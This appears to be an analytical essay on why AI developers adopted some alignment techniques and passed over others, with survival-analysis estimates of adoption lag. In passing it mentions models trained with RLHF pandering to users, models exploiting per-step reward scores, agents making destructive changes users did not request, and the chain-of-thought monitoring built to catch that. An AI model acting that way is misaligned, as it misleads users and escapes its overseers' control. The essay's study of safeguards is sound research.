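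Ease of removal may decide which of two safeguards a company uses for the same job, but it explains little about adoption in general. Five of the six adopted techniques work by training the main model, and a data filter is the hardest to revise. The difference between trained behaviour and external safeguards is also narrowing. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary for refusals, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky.

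### Surviving tests

Filtering and unlearning have the same aim, but filtering withstands further training far better. The Frontier Model Forum's report reflects this difference in its detailed discussion, which classes unlearning as exploratory, although its summary gives both as examples of a common type of mitigation.

Developers probably adopted filtering because it fit their existing work. They were already cleaning their data, so removing one more category was a small change. The evidence that filtering lasts came too late to explain their choice. When O'Brien and colleagues published the strongest evidence for filtering, in August 2025, they could already list several companies that said they filtered harmful content.

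Developers also adopted RLHF despite known faults. Bengio and colleagues note that it can make models pander to users, but developers kept it because it worked well enough and they had nothing better.

### Process reward models and substitutes

PRMs are the clearest exception to any simple rule that fit and usefulness determine adoption. They worked on language models, improved mathematical performance when used to rank answers, and met an obvious commercial need. In 2023 they would have looked at least as promising as constitutional AI had a year earlier. DeepSeek dropped them partly because a program could check final answers with very little compute.

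Deliberative alignment brought a form of process supervision to frontier models a month before DeepSeek reported giving up on PRMs. OpenAI describes the technique as a combination of process- and outcome-based supervision, because its fine-tuning examples include the chain of thought as well as the answer. During fine-tuning, the model imitates selected examples of reasoning, so there is no score for each step that it could exploit. OpenAI did use a learned judge in the reinforcement learning stage, but no program could have decided whether a reply followed a safety policy, just as no answer key could grade DeepSeek's proofs.

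Whether a substitute is good enough depends on when it fails. In Dung and Mai's example, ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent. If their failures coincide perfectly, that rises to 10% of the time, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. Classifiers can therefore adequately replace rerouting only if rerouting would mostly fail against the same attacks. No developer has published a comparison of which attacks defeat each. Some reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, objected to the industry's reliance on monitoring, arguing that "detection is not prevention". The Index advised Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection.

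### Immediate need

Misuse of chatbots became an urgent problem for developers well before side effects did, which helps explain why they adopted classifiers and not impact measures. The safety frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes require matching safeguards when a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability, and an agent that deletes the wrong file doesn't cross one. User complaints also create a need for new techniques. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that a model trained either to comply fully or to refuse handles requests about biology and cybersecurity badly, because it could often answer them safely in general terms.

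By 2026, unwanted actions by agents had become an urgent problem as well. OpenAI now monitors Astra's chain of thought and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions, including "destructive changes the user did not request". The monitoring covers nearly all of Astra's tool use and, according to OpenAI, takes significant computing power. Impact measures were designed for a similar concern, but OpenAI used a monitor, a kind of safeguard it already knew how to build. A new need leads developers to adopt some technique, but not necessarily the one researchers designed for it.

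### How much the comparison can bear

Hindsight affects the column on substitutes most. A technique that developers adopt becomes the substitute for its rivals, so adoption itself partly explains a clear difference between adopted and unadopted techniques in that column. Hindsight also affects the column on tests at scale, because few people outside the companies can afford to test a technique on a frontier model, and a company has little reason to do so unless it is already interested in the technique.

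Someone predicting adoption could have judged fit, harm to the product and immediate need more easily. If they had backed every technique that scored at least "partly" on all three, they would have picked nine of the twelve, including all six that developers adopted but also PRMs, rerouting and unlearning. The three factors are useful for ruling out techniques from an earlier era, but they poorly predict which of the rest developers adopted.

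Twelve cases are also very few. Three techniques score less than a full "yes" on working with language models, and all three are in the group that developers did not adopt. If fit had no bearing on adoption, the chance of that would be

$$\binom{6}{3} \bigg/ \binom{12}{3} = \frac{20}{220} \approx 9\%$$

and six columns give six chances to find such a pattern. Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the cases as independent. Constitutional AI, DPO and deliberative alignment all build on RLHF or its training pipeline, so the adopted group contains something closer to three separate successes than six. The factors also travel together. A technique that fits the pipeline is cheaper to test, gets tested on larger models, and has more chances to prove useful.

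Companies may have used some of these techniques without disclosing it, which could change the table. Only five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index answered its survey, and 16 of the survey's 34 questions were about whistleblowing. A company could have answered every question without revealing whether it had ever trained a model with rerouting.

### The best explanation for each case

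Some findings would shift the balance between the explanations more than others.

- *Impact measures* best support the view that researchers built them for a different kind of AI, although the method had serious faults of its own. If a developer reported training a tool-using agent with a computed penalty and abandoning it, failure in practice would become the better explanation. A successful trial would suggest that the method had been dormant.
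- *Inverse reinforcement learning* fits absorption as far as learning a reward from human choices goes. The cooperative version fits the "different kind of AI" view better. An assistant that tracked its uncertainty about users' goals, and outperformed an RLHF model on ordinary requests, would make dormancy more plausible.
- *Process reward models* are the best case of a technique that a developer tried and found wanting, with answer checkers as the main reason. That judgment would change if a small weight on step scores proved worth its cost in a frontier training run.
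- *Representation rerouting* best fits the view that substitutes overtook it. The decisive evidence would be a test of classifiers with and without rerouting on a frontier model. If rerouting stopped many attacks that classifiers missed, with few extra refusals, and companies still ignored it, the substitutes would no longer be a sufficient explanation.
- *Unlearning* failed its tests for open-weight models, while for closed models classifiers did much of the same work with less damage to nearby subjects. A large distilled model that withstood long retraining would undermine the first half of that account.
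- *Quantilizers* fit partial absorption, since best-of-$N$ sampling and a fixed KL penalty each keep part of the mechanism. A developer's document showing that it had set either one to limit the worst expected harm would make this a case of real adoption.

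## Whether techniques from outside the companies are less likely to be used

The remaining explanation is that companies passed over some techniques because outsiders invented them. At first sight, the record supports this. Rerouting and the unlearning method RMU came from the Center for AI Safety, Gray Swan and several universities. Cooperative IRL came from Berkeley, and quantilizers from MIRI. No frontier developer has publicly said that it uses any of them in full. Anthropic does use constitutional AI, which it invented, and OpenAI uses its own technique, deliberative alignment.

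Outside researchers face obstacles to getting their techniques used, but there is little evidence that companies are less willing to use a technique because it came from outside. If outside techniques are less likely to be used, an outsider could do good work and still have little chance of seeing it adopted.

### Obstacles for outsiders

Rerouting and RMU change a model's weights, so nobody can try them on a closed model through its developer's API. Even testing closed models is difficult for outsiders. Stanford HAI reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside safety research. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators who depend on companies' goodwill and get little time and limited access for testing.

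Outsiders therefore work on small open models or train their own. O'Brien and colleagues relied partly on donated GPUs for their study of data filtering. Training each of their models took about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, over 400 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such costs help explain why filtering went unstudied for so long, since the companies that could afford the experiments had competitive and legal reasons not to describe their pretraining.

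Secrecy also makes it hard to design a technique that fits a developer's process. A researcher who doesn't know what a developer does to a model after unlearning can't check whether the unlearning will survive it. Someone inside the company has to check, and it helps if this is part of their job. At OpenAI, the people who invent safety training methods often work on several in a row. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward based on short written rules, and four of the ten researchers also co-wrote the deliberative alignment paper. The inventors of rerouting could add it to their own small model, Cygnet, but not to GPT or Grok.

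### Techniques that break the pattern

Where a technique comes from can matter little. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) came out of Stanford in May 2023, with experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters. OpenAI published its main paper on process reward models (PRMs) the same month, but DPO was the technique that spread.

Developers adopted DPO even though its inventors had tested it only on small models, smaller than those used to test RMU. DPO had the advantage that developers could easily test it on large models themselves, because they already had the preference comparisons it needed and an RLHF run to measure it against.

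Relative reachability and MONA both came from DeepMind, and neither is known to be in use. Anthropic collaborated on the GRAM research but has not put GRAM's removable modules in a production model, and the collaboration did not lead to a test at frontier scale.

Li and colleagues introduced the WMDP benchmark and the unlearning method RMU in the same paper. xAI listed WMDP in its February 2025 draft framework, with an example limit of 65% on the biology questions (GPT-4 had scored 82.2%). It kept the benchmark in the August version, but neither document lists unlearning among the safeguards. Since the benchmark and the method came from the same researchers, their origin can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that running a benchmark doesn't change the model, while unlearning can make the product worse.

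xAI borrows from competitors too. The August framework says that the company trains its models to obey an instruction hierarchy, which ranks a developer's instructions above a user's, and cites the OpenAI paper on the method. If xAI's staff disliked other people's inventions, a rival's should have been the least welcome.

### People who cross over

Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety and co-wrote the papers on rerouting and RMU, is also a safety adviser to xAI, according to TIME. Fortune (2024) reports that he began advising Elon Musk on AI safety when Musk founded the company in 2023, and that the role pays $1 a year. Another co-author of the RMU paper, Jimmy Ba, listed xAI as an affiliation. These contacts may be how circuit breakers got into xAI's draft framework, though the company hasn't said so. xAI later dropped circuit breakers from the framework.

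OpenAI had a similar link through Zico Kolter, who helped invent rerouting and joined the company's board in August 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), two months after the paper came out. There is no public sign that the company has used the method.

So neither company can have ignored rerouting because it had never heard of the inventors. But advisers and board members don't run training, and rerouting may still have lacked an engineer with the time to make it work. Cooperative IRL is a somewhat better test, because Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the main papers at Berkeley, now works on safety at Google and co-wrote its account of Gemini 4 Argon. As far as the public record shows, having an inventor on staff was not enough to get the technique deployed either.

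People also leave the companies for outside organizations. The Center for AI Safety recruited its president, Devin Kim, from xAI, where Kim had worked on post-training. Paul Christiano helped invent RLHF at OpenAI, then left and founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center. In September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported his return as a director. The OpenAI Foundation specifies that he sits on its board and is a non-voting observer on the company's. If Christiano had developed RLHF at the non-profit instead, it would count as an outside technique.

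Joint work makes it even harder to say which techniques came from outside the companies. Math-Shepherd's first author was an intern at DeepSeek. *Deep Ignorance*, the filtering study, was a collaboration between a non-profit, a government institute and Oxford University, and a Cambridge fellowship partly funded Kyle O'Brien, one of its authors.

### Counting the twelve techniques

For a rough count, a technique is "inside" if companies that train frontier models did most of the early work on it. Six of the twelve techniques compared earlier are inside: RLHF, constitutional AI, deliberative alignment, safety classifiers, data filtering and PRMs. Classifiers and filtering have no single inventor, but they grew largely out of the companies' own moderation and data cleaning. The other six, DPO, rerouting, unlearning, quantilizers, IRL and impact measures, are outside.

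| | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | 5 | 1 |
| Outside | 1 | 5 |

This looks like a large difference. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. There are $\binom{12}{6} = 924$ ways to choose which six of the twelve techniques are adopted. In 36 of them, five of the six are inside techniques, and in one, all six are. Doubling the total allows for equally uneven splits in favour of outsiders:

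$$p = \frac{2 \times (36 + 1)}{924} \approx 0.08$$

Even this split is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. With six techniques on each side and six adopted in total, the result would be significant only if all six adopted techniques came from the same side.

The result also depends heavily on a few debatable labels.

| Change to the count | Inside adopted | Outside adopted | Two-sided $p$ |
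|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0.08 |
| Impact measures count as inside, because of DeepMind's part in them | 5 of 7 | 1 of 5 | 0.24 |
| RLHF, constitutional AI and deliberative alignment count as one technique | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.19 |
| Absorbed ideas (quantilizers and IRL) count as adopted | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.55 |
| DPO counts as not adopted, because Llama 3 was only close to the frontier | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0.015 |

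A single change of label can move the result from suggestive to nothing much, or to apparently strong.

Age is also confounded with origin. Researchers developed RLHF, IRL, quantilizers and impact measures before language models dominated the field, and all but RLHF are outside techniques. Those three had poor prospects regardless of origin, because they needed parts that a language model lacks or solved a problem that developers didn't yet have. Without these four techniques, four of five inside techniques were used, compared with one of three outside ones, and $p$ rises to 0.46. Eight cases are too few to show whether origin matters.

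The scale of testing is harder to separate from a technique's origin, because origin may affect how large a model the technique is tested on. Anthropic tested constitutional AI on much larger models than Zou and colleagues used for rerouting. If a company ignores a technique because nobody has tested it on a large model, and its inventors had no large model to use, then being outside the company did matter. In that case, the remedy would be to give outside researchers access to large models, and changing the company's attitude toward them would achieve little.

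### Publication after use

A company can also wait to publish a technique until it knows that the technique works. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* came out in 2024 and says that the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023. For an unsafe request, the rules might ask for a brief apology and a refusal without judgmental language. A fixed language model checks each answer against the rules, and a simple formula turns the results into a reward. Deliberative alignment was also in use when its paper appeared.

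Such papers can't fail to be adopted, which raises the apparent success rate of inside ideas. Suppose that a company and a group of outsiders each have 20 ideas, and that 5 of each 20 end up in products. The outsiders publish all 20 of theirs, so their success rate is 25%. The company publishes the 5 it uses and 3 of the rest, so its rate looks like 5 out of 8, or 63%. In general, if a company uses a share $u$ of its ideas, and is $q$ times as likely to publish an unused idea as a used one, then

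$$\text{apparent adoption rate} = \frac{u}{u + (1-u)\,q}$$

To turn a true rate of one in six into the five in six counted above, $q$ would have to be 0.04, meaning companies would be 25 times as likely to publish an idea they use as one they don't. This seems too extreme, given that DeepMind published relative reachability and MONA, and OpenAI published its work on PRMs. Publication after use probably explains only part of the gap.

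The evidence on how companies choose what to publish is mixed. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post that draws on conversations with current and former staff, expresses confidence that leading developers keep some safety research internal, but its explanations are much more tentative. One is that a company might hide a technique that is too expensive to use, to avoid criticism for not using it. A count of published techniques would then miss some that were developed inside companies and never deployed. The post quotes an OpenAI researcher who says the company publishes most of its research on extreme risks, and a former employee who met resistance to publishing such work. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, another former employee says that OpenAI's review process affects which projects people are willing to start.

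Use of outside techniques is also easier to miss. A company that writes a paper on its own method can easily mention there that its products use it, but it can use somebody else's method without writing anything. We know DPO has been used because Meta and Mistral described how they trained models that anyone can download.

### Data that would settle the matter

A better study would start with defined sets of techniques and products instead of famous successes and failures. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) did something like this for the security of AI agents, comparing 59 academic papers with 21 production systems as of April 2026. Three mechanisms each appeared in at least 14 of the systems: asking the user to approve actions, limiting what the agent can reach, and letting the user write rules. None of the systems used labels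 that mark which data to trust, or intent anchoring, in which a model checks each action against the user's request.

Wang and colleagues conclude that academics favour mechanisms that industry doesn't deploy, but their figures support this less strongly than they suggest. User-written rules were the subject of 13 papers, more than any other category, and 14 systems used them. Of the 35 papers counted across the five categories, 22 were on mechanisms in wide use. The study doesn't record who invented each mechanism, so it can't test whether a mechanism's origin affects its use, but its method could be extended to do so.

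The sample would have to be much larger than twelve. If companies adopted half of the techniques developed inside them and a quarter of those from outside, a study would need about 65 of each for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result ($p < 0.05$). Companies' safety frameworks won't supply the data. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance.

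The most useful evidence would be companies' internal records of what they tried, including ideas they never published. If companies rarely try outside techniques but keep the same share of them as of their own, outsiders mainly need access and someone inside to run the trial. If companies try both kinds equally often but drop more of the outside ones after equally good results, that would be evidence of prejudice.

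## How leaving out the failures distorts the lag record

A record that contains only successes also distorts estimates of the adoption lag, the time from a technique's first publication to its first deployment in a frontier model. The average lag of adopted techniques may be accurate, but someone choosing what to work on now doesn't know whether developers will ever adopt a given technique. That person needs to know the chance that it will be in use within, say, three or five years, which the average can't show because it leaves out techniques that were never adopted.

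In an online discussion of AI timelines, one alignment researcher estimated that implementing, testing and deploying the field's best idea at any given time would take about 18 months. This may be right, but the 18 months start only after a developer has picked the idea. Cooperative IRL was proposed ten years ago, and no developer is known to have picked it.

### Techniques that are still waiting

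Krakovna and colleagues published relative reachability in 2018, and by December 2026 no frontier developer had said it uses the method. We don't know its adoption lag, only that it is at least eight years unless a company is using the method in secret.

Statisticians call this a censored case. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains that such cases are normal in cancer research. Some patients have not relapsed when a study ends, and others lose touch with the researchers, so their recorded time without relapse is shorter than the true one. Leaving these patients out would make relapse look quicker and more certain than it is.

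The standard remedy is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which dates from 1958 and uses each case for as long as anyone observed it. Kaplan and Meier wrote of "death", but *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* points out that this can stand for any event that either happens or doesn't. Here the event is adoption. The share of techniques still unadopted after $t$ years is

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

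where $t_j$ is a time at which developers adopted something, $d_j$ is the number of techniques they adopted then, and $n_j$ is the number that were still waiting and under observation just before. A technique that is only three years old counts towards $n_j$ for three years and then drops out of the calculation.

### An invented example

Suppose researchers published ten techniques. Developers adopted six of them, after 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6 years. They had not adopted the other four when observation ended, 3, 5, 8 and 10 years after publication. The six adopted techniques have a mean lag of 3 years and a median of 2.5. The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses all ten techniques.

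| Year | Waiting just before | Adopted | Fraction left waiting | Still unadopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.32 |

The number of unadopted techniques under observation falls from 7 to 5 after year 3 because developers adopted one and observation of another ended. The unadopted share first drops below half at year 4, so the median wait is 4 years. About a third of the techniques remain unadopted after year 6.

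The difference is larger for someone who needs a technique in use by a fixed date. Of the adopted techniques, 67% were in use within three years, but the estimate for all ten techniques, adopted or not, is 40%. Within five years, the figures are 83% and 52%.

Counting every unadopted technique as a failure would instead understate adoption. Six of the ten techniques were adopted, or 60%, but the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share adopted by year 6 is 68%, because two of the four others had not yet had six years to be adopted.

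With so few cases, the later figures are very uncertain. Clark and colleagues warn that the end of a survival curve is often hard to interpret for this reason. By one common approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.32 estimate runs from about 0.06 to 0.63.

Now suppose someone argues that developers adopted the eight-year-old technique under another name at year 7. (Whether that counts depends on whether the original argument for the technique still holds for what developers run.)

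| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lag of adopted techniques | 3.0 years | 3.6 years |
| Median lag of adopted techniques | 2.5 years | 3 years |
| Kaplan-Meier median | 4 years | 4 years |
| Unadopted at the end | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Counting one more technique as adopted makes the adopted techniques look slower, because that technique took a long time to be adopted. The Kaplan-Meier median doesn't move, since the curve had already passed the halfway point at year 4. But the unadopted share halves, because only two techniques were still under observation at year 7 and one of them now counts as adopted. A single disputed label can therefore barely affect the typical wait while greatly changing the share of techniques that developers seem never to adopt.

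### Never or not yet

The estimate can't tell us whether developers will never adopt the remaining third or just haven't done so yet. Statisticians have models for populations in which some members never have the event. They call these cure models, because they first used them in the 1940s for cancer patients whose disease doesn't return. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, give the most common form:

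$$S(t) = (1-p) + p\,S_u(t)$$

For techniques, $p$ is the share that developers will eventually adopt, and $S_u(t)$ is the fraction of that share not yet adopted after $t$ years. Marketing researchers used a similar model for the spread of cash machines among 3,689 banks, to estimate separately whether a bank would install them and when.

Very different values of $p$ can fit the same data. In one model in the table, developers eventually adopt every technique, and each year they adopt 17% of those still waiting. In the other, they never adopt a fifth of the techniques, and each year they adopt 24% of the others still waiting.

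| Years since publication | Kaplan-Meier | All eventually adopted | A fifth never adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 20 | Not observed | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Data from ten techniques could not distinguish between these models, although their estimates for year 20 differ tenfold. Only longer observation would help. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a test that compares the quiet period after the last event with an equally long period just before it. If the earlier period contained many events, the events have probably run out. In a leukaemia trial with 261 patients, the last relapse, death or treatment failure came at 4.6 years, and observation continued for another 2.7 years. The 2.7 years before the last event contained 19 events, more than the 10 the test requires,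 so the researchers could reasonably estimate the share of long-term survivors.

In the invented example, the quiet period lasts from year 6 to year 10, and the four years before it contain three adoptions. The example could never pass with only six adoptions in total, and the twelve real techniques compared earlier couldn't either, because developers adopted only six of them. Anyone who gives a precise figure for the share of alignment techniques that developers will never adopt is therefore guessing. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a reanalysis of six cancer trials in which cure models fitted too early gave misleading estimates of average survival, and nobody could have predicted whether the estimates would be too high or too low.

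### Short lags in a young field

A list of adopted techniques leaves out those still awaiting adoption. Statisticians call this right truncation, as distinct from censoring, where those techniques stay in the data. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, give the example of a new epidemic in which researchers have data only on people who have died. People who will die after a longer illness are missing, so the illness looks shorter than it is. Similarly, a technique published in 2024 can be on a list of adopted techniques today only if developers adopted it within about two years.

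This bias is worse in a growing field. Suppose developers adopt half of all techniques after one year and the other half after five, so the true mean lag is three years. If the number of new techniques doubles every year, the one-year adoptions in any given year outnumber the five-year ones by 16 to 1, and their mean lag is

$$\frac{16 \times 1 + 1 \times 5}{17} \approx 1.2 \text{ years}$$

*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from early 2020. The average time from catching COVID-19 to having symptoms was estimated at 3.49 days, but correcting for truncation raised it to 4.69 days. The uncorrected estimate would have suggested a quarantine of 10 days instead of 14.

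A run of quick adoptions isn't good evidence that companies have become faster at using safety research. A fair comparison would take all the techniques published in 2018 and all those published in 2024, and measure what share of each group was in use two years later.

### Reversals and revivals

The Kaplan-Meier estimate counts only a technique's first adoption, not what happens afterwards. A record built this way would show the KL penalty as a lasting success, although several recent recipes for training reasoning models leave it out. To show such reversals, the record has to include "dropped" as a separate state with its own date. In the invented example, developers adopt 68% of the techniques by year 6. If they had since dropped both of the techniques they adopted at year 2, only 48% would still be in use at year 6.

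Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug turns out to be harmful after approval. Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, followed treatments for acute injuries from small-animal experiments to use in people. Of the seven drugs they counted as successes of any kind, six later raised major safety concerns.

DeepSeek's first reversal on process reward models (PRMs) should be recorded differently. The company tried PRMs and gave up on them without saying it had deployed them, so the record should show a failed trial that ended before adoption, with no adoption date.

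The lag of a revived technique can be counted from its first publication or from its revival. Suppose the technique adopted at year 6 had been neglected for its first four years. Counting from its revival shortens its lag from 6 years to 2, which cuts the mean for adopted techniques from 3 years to 2.3 and the Kaplan-Meier median from 4 to 3. Someone with a new idea should count from first publication, because their idea may be neglected too. Someone thinking of reviving an old idea should count from revival, but has to include failed revivals, which are much harder to find.

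### Abandoned ideas

The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that cases that drop out of observation have the same prospects as those that remain. Clark and colleagues explain that this assumption fails when patients leave a trial because their condition is getting worse. Alignment researchers also stop writing about techniques that seem unpromising, and nobody then improves the code or tests it on a new model. If a record covers each technique only until its last paper, the estimate will treat abandoned techniques as if they were still as likely to be deployed as the rest.

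Suppose the techniques observed for 3 and 5 years were proposed 10 years ago and are still unadopted, but the record keepers stopped following them when papers about them stopped appearing. Recording both as unadopted for 10 years raises the unadopted share after year 6 from 0.32 to 0.40.

Another approach is to treat abandonment as a competing risk, an outcome that rules out the one of interest. *A parametric mixture cure rate model with competing risks* (2026) does this and also allows for a share of cases that never have the event. For alignment techniques, though, abandonment doesn't rule out later adoption. DeepSeek went back to grading a model's reasoning ten months after it reported giving up on process reward models.

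Even if a record follows every technique to the same date, new techniques have short histories, so the estimate assumes their later years will resemble those of older ones. That assumption is doubtful when many of the older techniques, such as impact measures, were meant for another kind of AI. Pooling them with techniques designed for language models may make the estimate too pessimistic about the newer group. Separate curves for the two groups would be better, but there are hardly enough cases to draw even a single curve.

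### What happened to 101 medical discoveries

Medicine has better records, and John Ioannidis's team used them to follow discoveries forward in time. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) identified 101 articles, published in six leading journals from 1979 to 1983, that clearly promised a new treatment or way to prevent disease. By October 2002, 27 of the discoveries had led to at least one published randomised trial, and 19 to a trial with a favourable result. Five were licensed for use in patients, and doctors used only one of those extensively.

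In 2008 some of the same researchers worked backwards from treatments that very highly cited studies from 1990 to 2004 had described as effective, looking for the first description of each. According to Science-Based Medicine's *the life cycle of translational research*, which quotes the results, the median lag was 24 years, or 27 counting from the first drug of the same class. Treatments that later research contradicted, at least in part, had a median lag of 44 years, compared with 17 for the others, so the overall lag also depends on whether one counts the contradicted treatments.

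The backward study could not include discoveries that led nowhere, so it could give the impression that a promising discovery takes about 24 years to reach patients. In the forward study, about 95% of discoveries had not been licensed after roughly 20 years, and nearly three-quarters had not even had a randomised trial. The backward study stops at a famous paper and the forward study at a licence, but that can't account for such a difference.

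In the forward study, a discovery that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to lead to one later, which suggests that a long wait is a bad sign. Discoveries with an author from industry reached human testing about eight times as fast (confidence interval 3 to 19). Ioannidis (2004), in *Materializing research promises*, took this to mean that companies mostly develop research they have been part of from the beginning. The pattern among alignment techniques is similar and just as hard to interpret, because companies may have joined the projects that were most likely to work.

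The failures can easily drop out again when later research is summarised. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) examined 367 treatments using the Kaplan-Meier method. Its summary gives median times from animal experiments of 5 years to any human study, 7 to a randomised trial and 10 to approval. These figures cover only the treatments that reached each stage, and just 14 had been approved. Ineichen and colleagues report that they could not estimate medians for the whole group because fewer than half of the treatments had reached human studies. A reader who saw only the summary could easily take 10 years as the usual wait for approval.

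The lengths of these lags don't carry over to AI. A new drug needs years of trials before anyone may sell it, while a developer can put a training method into its next model. Medicine also has public lists of licensed drugs, and no such list exists for training methods.

### What a sound record would report

A sound record would start from published techniques instead of products. Researchers would choose a period, list every technique published during it that met a fixed standard, such as a successful test on a language model, and track them all to the same date. For each technique, they would record when it was first published, when a developer first said it was in use, when anyone dropped or readopted it, and when they last checked its status.

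They would also have to agree on what to measure. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on delays in medical research and found that few were comparable. Three sources gave the well-known figure of 17 years, but each measured a different part of the process. One added up averages from separate studies of different stages. Morris and colleagues suspect the agreement may come partly from the difficulty of tracing anything further back.

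Some lags are negative. Ineichen and colleagues found 49 treatments for which the first animal experiment came after the first human trial. OpenAI had used rule-based rewards since March 2023 but didn't publish them until 2024. The record should list such cases separately, since an outsider with a new idea can't use them to estimate how long the wait will be.

The success rate of animal research depends on how strictly success is defined. Entwistle and colleagues classified 83 drugs whose animal studies had led to human trials. Only 3 of them, or 3.6%, were new kinds of drug approved for the condition tested in animals. Counting the 4 approved with some qualification raises the total to 7, and counting the 29 approved for a different condition raises it to 36. Even 3.6% is too high for animal research as a whole, because it excludes animal studies that never led to a human trial.

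The record's keepers could use these entries to report the share of techniques in use 2, 5 and 10 years after publication, with confidence intervals and the number still under observation at each point. They would give a median lag only if developers had adopted at least half of the techniques. Charniga and colleagues recommend publishing estimates both with and without the correction for truncation, which would let readers see how much the correction changes the estimates.

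The entries for the five techniques examined here would look roughly like this in December 2026.

| Technique | First published | Strict version | Loose version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact measures (relative reachability) | 2018 | Waiting for at least 8 years | The same |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 2000 | Waiting for 26 years | Adopted after about 22 years, as part of RLHF |
| Process reward models | 2022 | Waiting for 4 years | Adopted after about 3 years, as a grader of proofs, and withdrawn two weeks later |
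| Representation rerouting | 2024 | Waiting for about 2½ years | Adopted within about 2 years, if probes count |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 2024 | Waiting for about 2½ years | The same |

In the strict version, developers have adopted none of the five techniques, so there is no lag to average. In the loose version, they have adopted three, with a mean lag of 9 years. The mean is 2½ years without inverse reinforcement learning, whose place on the list depends on whether RLHF is a form of it.
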